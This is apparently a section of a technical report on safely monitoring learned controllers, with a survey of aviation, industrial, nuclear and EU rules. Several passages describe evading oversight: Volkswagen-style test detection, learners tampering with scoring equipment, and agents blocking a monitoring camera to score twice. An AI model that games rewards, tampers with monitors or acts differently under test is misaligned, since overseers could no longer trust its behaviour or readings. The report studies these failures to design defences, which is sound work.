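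In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the official emissions test. The software used signals such as speed, steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running, and applied the full emission controls only under test conditions. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

The laboratory's instruments were also independent of the car, and they measured its exhaust correctly. The road test succeeded because the software did not recognise the conditions as a test. An independent instrument is therefore not enough if the controller can detect when the instrument is in use. Inspections should look like normal operation to the controller, or the instrument should run all the time.

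The Volkswagen case shows that a few ordinary signals are enough for software to recognise a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote this software deliberately, so the case does not show that a learned controller would do the same. However, a controller trained to do well in inspections that always followed the same pattern could learn to behave differently during them without anyone intending it. Discrepancies can also take a long time to explain. Volkswagen admitted the cause to regulators more than a year after the researchers published their results in spring 2014.

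### Checking readings against physics

Conservation laws let a monitor check sensors that measure different things. In a water-cooled chiller, the heat released to the cooling tower should roughly equal the heat removed from the building's water plus the electrical power of the compressor. The heat removed from the water is

Q = ṁc(T_return − T_supply),

where ṁ is the mass of water flowing per second and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree.

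Suppose the chiller cools 50 kg of water per second by 5 °C, removing about 1,050 kW of heat. The compressor adds 200 kW, so the tower should receive about 1,250 kW. If the supply thermometer reads 2 °F (1.1 °C) too low, the calculated heat removal rises to 1,280 kW and the heat expected at the tower rises to 1,480 kW, but the meters on the tower side still show 1,250 kW.

This check could settle the earlier disagreement between two thermometers, because the balance holds with only one of their readings. The check needs accurate meters on both sides and a period of steady operation. An error of 0.2°F would change the result by only about 2%, which errors in the flow meters could easily mask.

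Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, propose a check that uses only the controller's commands. They calculate in advance which commands could occur while the plant remains safe, even if someone is falsifying its sensor readings without triggering the usual fault detector. A command outside this range shows that false readings are driving the plant out of its safe set.

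Escudero and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated three-tank system. The monitor needs no extra sensors, but a command within the range does not prove that the plant is safe. The calculation also assumes linear models of the plant and the controller, which a neural network controller would not normally fit.

### Test signals

*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (Noom, Soloviev and colleagues, 2024) points out that watching normal operation can miss faults, because feedback may keep the data looking normal. A small deliberate change to the commands can reveal more, since readings that don't respond as the plant should indicate a fault.

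The test signal has to be secret if someone might be falsifying the readings. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) explains that whoever controls a sensor and knows the controller's rule can work out each command, and so what response to report. Adding a small random signal to the commands removes this advantage, because only genuine readings will correlate with that signal. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) describes the method as an active defence. With a learned controller, the gate should add the signal, so that the controller does not know it either.

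Suppose the gate randomly raises or lowers a chiller's setpoint by 0.5°F every five minutes, and the water responds within that time. A working thermometer should read 1°F higher on average in the raised periods than in the lowered ones. If other random variation has a standard deviation of 1°F, the standard error of this difference is 0.2°F after 100 periods, or a little over eight hours. A thermometer stuck at one value would show no difference, which is five standard errors below the expected 1°F. With setpoint changes of 0.1°F, reaching the same certainty would take almost nine days.

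A thermometer that always reads 2°F too low would pass the test because its reading still rises and falls with the water's temperature. So the test would not help with the two thermometers that disagree. Wan and colleagues conclude more generally that, for a common type of linear model, repeating the available tests does not help if none of them distinguishes two states.

Choosing the best test signal can take a lot of computation. Noom and colleagues cite an earlier method that needed 7.5 hours to plan the inputs for a problem with three possible inputs and three simple models. They save time by minimising an upper bound on the probability of a wrong diagnosis instead of the probability itself, but they tested this only in simulation. On a real plant, the signal must also be small enough to keep the state within its limits, and it may add wear to valves and motors.

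### Recalibration and later audits

Recalibration corrects the constant errors that test signals don't reveal. A technician compares the sensor with a more accurate reference and adjusts it to match. The right interval depends on how fast the sensor can drift and how much error the safety margin allows. If a level gauge drifts by at most 5 cm a week and the margin allows for an error of 10 cm, the technician should recalibrate the gauge at least every two weeks.

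A learned controller may have adapted to the error that a recalibration corrects, so engineers should use stricter limits afterward until they have retrained and tested the controller. They should also record the size of each correction, since it indicates how far off earlier readings may have been, including those used for training.

Auditors check results that the sensors may have missed. For the robot that opened the wrong drawer, a person could look at the cabinet afterwards instead of relying on the camera-based score. Auditors should choose the runs at random so that the controller cannot behave differently in the ones they check.

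Finding rare failures requires many checks. If one run in 200 has a hidden failure, a random sample of 100 runs has only a 39% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about 600 runs. Audits also come too late to prevent the harm they find. They are useful against problems that build up slowly or repeat, but are a poor defence against a single catastrophic failure.

### Approval before the result

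Engineers can also change what the controller learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score comes after the action, so the action can distort it. A supervisor can avoid this problem by scoring each proposed action before the controller carries it out. But waiting for a person before every action is usually too slow.

Decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues, avoids the wait. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, the supervisor gives feedback on the other, and only that feedback affects training.

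Suppose a robot chooses equally often between working, which deserves a score of 1, and moving the scoring equipment, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score comes next. With ordinary approval, working earns 1 and moving the equipment earns 10. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 points appear half the time, whichever action the robot asks about. Questions about working then score 6 on average, and questions about moving the equipment score 5, so training favours working.

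This method relies on the distortion adding the same amount to the score of every possible answer. It could fail if moving the equipment raised only the scores for that action. The supervisor also has to judge an action's long-term effects accurately.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on REALab's task of collecting apples. These are the results for one family of learning methods (policy gradients), along with two learners trained on ordinary rewards:

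| What the learner trained on | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it could distort | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it could not distort | 6% | 14.8 |

Judging from the last row, about 6% of episodes involve accidental contact with the blocks, so decoupled approval seems to have removed most of the deliberate-looking tampering. Approval alone made the larger difference because the learner looked only one step ahead. With Q-learning, another family of methods, decoupling lowered the rate from 26% to 12%. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which engineers of a real machine would not have.

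*MONA* (2025) also replaces later rewards with an overseer's approval. The learner considers only the near future, while the overseer judges long-term effects. In one test, set in a small grid world, the learner should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice if it first blocks the monitoring camera with another box.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original experiment's data, that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect approver, exploitation fell to 0% and intended behaviour rose to 99.9%.

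Heath then replaced the perfect approver with a learned one. The best version also showed no exploitation, but the learner did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs and mostly failed to finish it. A learner that rarely finishes the task provides little evidence that the approver can prevent exploitation. Heath also trained the learner for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might improve the results or bring the exploitation back.

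The quality of the approval affects safety as well as performance. In the same grid world, *MONA* reports that learners exploited the camera more often with very noisy approval than with no approval. For a building's cooling system, engineers could score a sample of proposed settings each day before seeing the resulting readings. They would first need to use an instrument that the controller cannot influence to test whether their scores predict what the system does.

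## What do standards and laws require?

An engineer who wants to run a learned controller in an aircraft or a chemical plant usually has to persuade a regulator as well. The practical question is whether the controller may itself perform a safety function, one that people rely on to prevent an accident, or must leave that to a conventional layer. As of October 2026, few rules forbid learned safety functions outright. But where a failure could kill someone, there is seldom an agreed way to show that a network is safe enough, so a conventional layer usually has to perform the function, with driving the main exception.

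Unlike laws, standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires their use. Even when a standard is voluntary, following it is often the easiest way to get approval.

### Aviation

The clearest requirements are in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It allows the learned controller to remain "unassured", meaning it lacks the evidence that aviation software normally needs, if the parts around it are assured. Those parts are a monitor, a switch, a fallback controller and an input manager, which checks data before the monitor or the fallback uses them. The worse the consequences of a controller failure, the more rigorously designers have to develop these parts. ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind and still lists it as active.

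Designers also have to work out where the protection exists. ASTM defines the coverage as

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M,

where D_RF is the set of conditions in which at least one fallback works, and D_M is the set in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour. Suppose a drone's parachute needs 30 m of height to open, and cutting the motors is acceptable below 3 m. Even with a monitor that works everywhere, the drone has no protection between 3 m and 30 m, and it crosses that gap on every flight. The standard allows the system to operate only within its coverage, so this drone needs another fallback, such as a conventional autopilot that can land it.

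SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are instead setting out how to assure the network itself. Their committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), say the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, and only up to assurance level C. That level is for functions whose failure would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, while level A, the highest, is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The first issue would not cover a network with sole control of an airliner near the ground, which would need a higher level than C. It also excludes policies trained by reinforcement learning, like the one on InnoCube, because the committee has left that technique to a second issue.

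The first ballot on the standard drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, is writing the rules that such standards would support. EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels, from information processing with no link to decisions (level 0) to automated operation with little or no human intervention (level 3). Its first proposed rules, published in November 2025 as NPA 2025-07, cover levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists people or acts under their oversight. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Comments closed in March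 2026, and EASA had not answered them as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also released a draft concept paper that would extend its non-binding guidance to reinforcement learning and level 3.

EASA applies its earlier concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules did not foresee. Britain's regulator, the CAA, has drawn on the same guidance in its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager gave the example of a system that detects other air traffic but does not fly the aircraft, and he thought it might be certified early in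 2026.

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos argue that aviation has no acceptable means of compliance for reinforcement learning, and so no legal framework for deploying it safely. Their claim is fair when applied to certifying the policy itself. ASTM's standard offers a way around the problem, at least for drones, if the aviation authority accepts it.

### Factories, roads and reactors

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, which reduces a risk by a factor of at least 10, to SIL 4, which reduces it by at least 10,000. The 2010 edition marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for correcting faults in software at SIL 2 and above. A developer can depart from this recommendation with a justification, but few assessors are likely to accept a neural network on those terms. The network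 can still run the plant if a separate conventional system performs the safety function.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes between AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, AI that only helps engineers develop one, and AI that is isolated well enough to have no effect on one. It also sorts models into those that engineers can assess with existing standards, those for which extra methods can fill the gaps, and those for which nobody knows adequate methods. A small network with a few named inputs might fall in the second group, while a vision-language-action policy probably belongs in the third. The report contains no requirements. A planned specification, TS 22440, is meant to supply them but was still a draft in 2025.

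Road rules are more permissive because no conventional program recognises pedestrians well enough to replace the networks. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in December 2024, allows learned components in safety-related functions and calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the training data, the model and its performance after release. UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied to automated lane keeping since 2021, sets requirements for how the car behaves, regardless of the technology it uses. For example, if a driver ignores a request to take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre that minimises risk, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. A broader UN regulation, which would also cover cars without a driver, was due for a vote in June 2026. The United States does not use the UN approval system, so neither UN regulation governs Waymo's cars there.

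American reactor rules are the strictest about separation. They require the protection system, which shuts the reactor down, to be separate enough from the control systems that it still works when a control system fails. A learned controller therefore belongs on the control side. Grosvenor and colleagues summarise a 2024 assessment, prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, of where the commission's regulatory framework falls short for AI. By their account, the assessment expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles and warns of conditions that differ from the training data, rare inputs, opaque models and the lack of a correct answer to test against. They add that Part 57, a rule for microreactors proposed in 2026, anticipates autonomous operation.

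Grosvenor and colleagues also claim that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" an independent check on learned components. That claim is too strong, and it favours the product they describe. The sources they list include a gap assessment, a proposed rule and regulators' concept papers. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE, which they count as support, is mainly about assuring the network itself.

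### European Union law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. For a plant that cannot simply stop, the designer has to create that safe state, usually with a fallback controller.

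The article sets no reaction time. A stop button might satisfy its wording even if the machine can cause harm before anyone can press it, although a regulator could object that such oversight is ineffective. EASA notes in its guidance that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

Article 14 covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic management and in critical digital infrastructure. The Act's examples include fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A program that only saves energy on cooling is probably not covered, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Separate laws cover aircraft and cars, but those laws must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements.

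None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as the infrastructure above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has the most explicit requirements for learned controllers. A component with "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning may perform a safety function only after an independent body has assessed it. Whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving is debatable. A machine with a self-evolving control system must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, people must be able to correct it at all times, and nothing it learns may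 alter its safety settings in a hazardous way.

### Four points of comparison

| Text | Independence of the monitor | Human override | Logging | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Assured monitor, switch and fallback; no demand for separate sensors | A person may act as the fallback | No numbered requirement | Upgrades to the controller need little new approval |
| EASA's guidance | Depends on the safety assessment | Workable means of override and recovery | Monitoring for drift, incidents and unexpected behaviour | Configuration control and change management |
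| IEC 61508 (2010) | Safety functions independent of others, or all built to the safety standard | No general requirement | Time and cause of each demand on the safety system | Analysis of the effects, then a return to the affected stage of development |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No separate monitor required | Driver can take over by steering or braking | Activations, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres | Manufacturer checks whether an update affects the approval |
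| US reactor rules | Protection separate from control | Manual start of protective actions | Records of changes and their evaluation | Some changes need approval in advance |
| AI Act | None required | Article 14 | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | New assessment after a substantial change, unless the provider planned it at the first one |
| Machinery Regulation | None required | Correction possible at all times | Data on safety decisions for one year, software versions for five | Learning must stay within the approved safety limits |

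Override under the ASTM standard is weaker than it looks, because only the monitor may command the switch. A person serving as the fallback therefore cannot take control until the monitor selects them. An operator's stop switch has to be outside the system that the standard describes.

The last column matters most for a controller like BCOOLER, which its team retrained every day. ASTM's approach would allow daily retraining because the assured parts stay the same. The AI Act would allow it only if the provider had described the changes in advance. The first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard excludes models that keep learning in service.

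### Does any rule cover a controller that affects its monitor?

None of these texts directly addresses a controller that changes the signals its monitor relies on. The ASTM standard comes closest on the technical side. It requires the input manager to check all data for dynamic consistency by comparing independently measured quantities using a known model, much like the heat balance on a chiller. This check would expose many false readings, but the standard does not require designers to look for ways the controller could make an accurate sensor misleading, such as the uneven mixing of water described earlier.

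The AI Act does mention feedback. Providers have to examine their data for harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", according to the clause quoted on an EASA slide. Article 15 adds that systems that keep learning must reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding into later inputs. BCOOLER's retraining on the results of its own commands was a loop of this general kind. But both clauses concern bias in what the system learns or produces, so they may not cover a monitor that misreads the plant because of the controller's actions.

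Industrial and nuclear rules encourage separate sensors for the controller and the monitor, but both sets of sensors still measure the same plant, so the controller's actions may still affect the accuracy of the monitor's readings. A rule could close this gap by requiring designers to show, for each signal the monitor uses, how much the controller's permitted commands can change that signal's error.

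### Is it enough to certify the outer layer?

One argument for certifying only the monitor, gate and fallback is that testing can prove little about a learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues give the limit for the worst failures in commercial aviation as one in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a network meets this limit, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to complete those hours, and the testing would have to start again after each retraining. Engineers can instead analyse a simple gate. That analysis stays valid when the controller is retrained, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that it gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. On the same grounds, Cofer accepts that a network may still behave unexpectedly, as long as the architecture keeps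 that behaviour from affecting safety.

Even supporters do not take this to mean that any controller will do. Hobbs and colleagues state that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the controller, and ASTM advises against using it to make up for poor design. Simple arithmetic supports them. If a controller needs rescuing f times a year and the outer layer fails in a fraction p of those cases, accidents occur at a rate of

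f × p.

Suppose the outer layer fails once in 1,000 demands. If the controller triggers it once a year, the plant has an accident every 1,000 years on average. If a retrained version triggers it once a day, the average falls to 2.7 years, even though the outer layer is unchanged and its certificate is still valid.

IEC 61508 already addresses part of this problem. It treats a safety function differently depending on whether it is needed more than once a year, so approval of the outer layer assumes something about how often the controller will trigger it. A regulator could make that assumption explicit by setting a maximum rate of interventions and suspending any controller version that exceeds it. In the example, a week of operation would be enough to show that the retrained controller exceeds the limit.

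The harder objection to certifying only the outer layer is that this layer was never built to recognise some hazards, such as the closed freeway lanes in Waymo's recalls. Safety then depends on the network, whether or not anyone has certified it. Certifying the outer layer alone is therefore reasonable for a chiller, because separate instruments can measure the few temperatures, pressures and flows that pose its main dangers. For a car in traffic or a robot in a kitchen, the regulator also needs evidence about the network.
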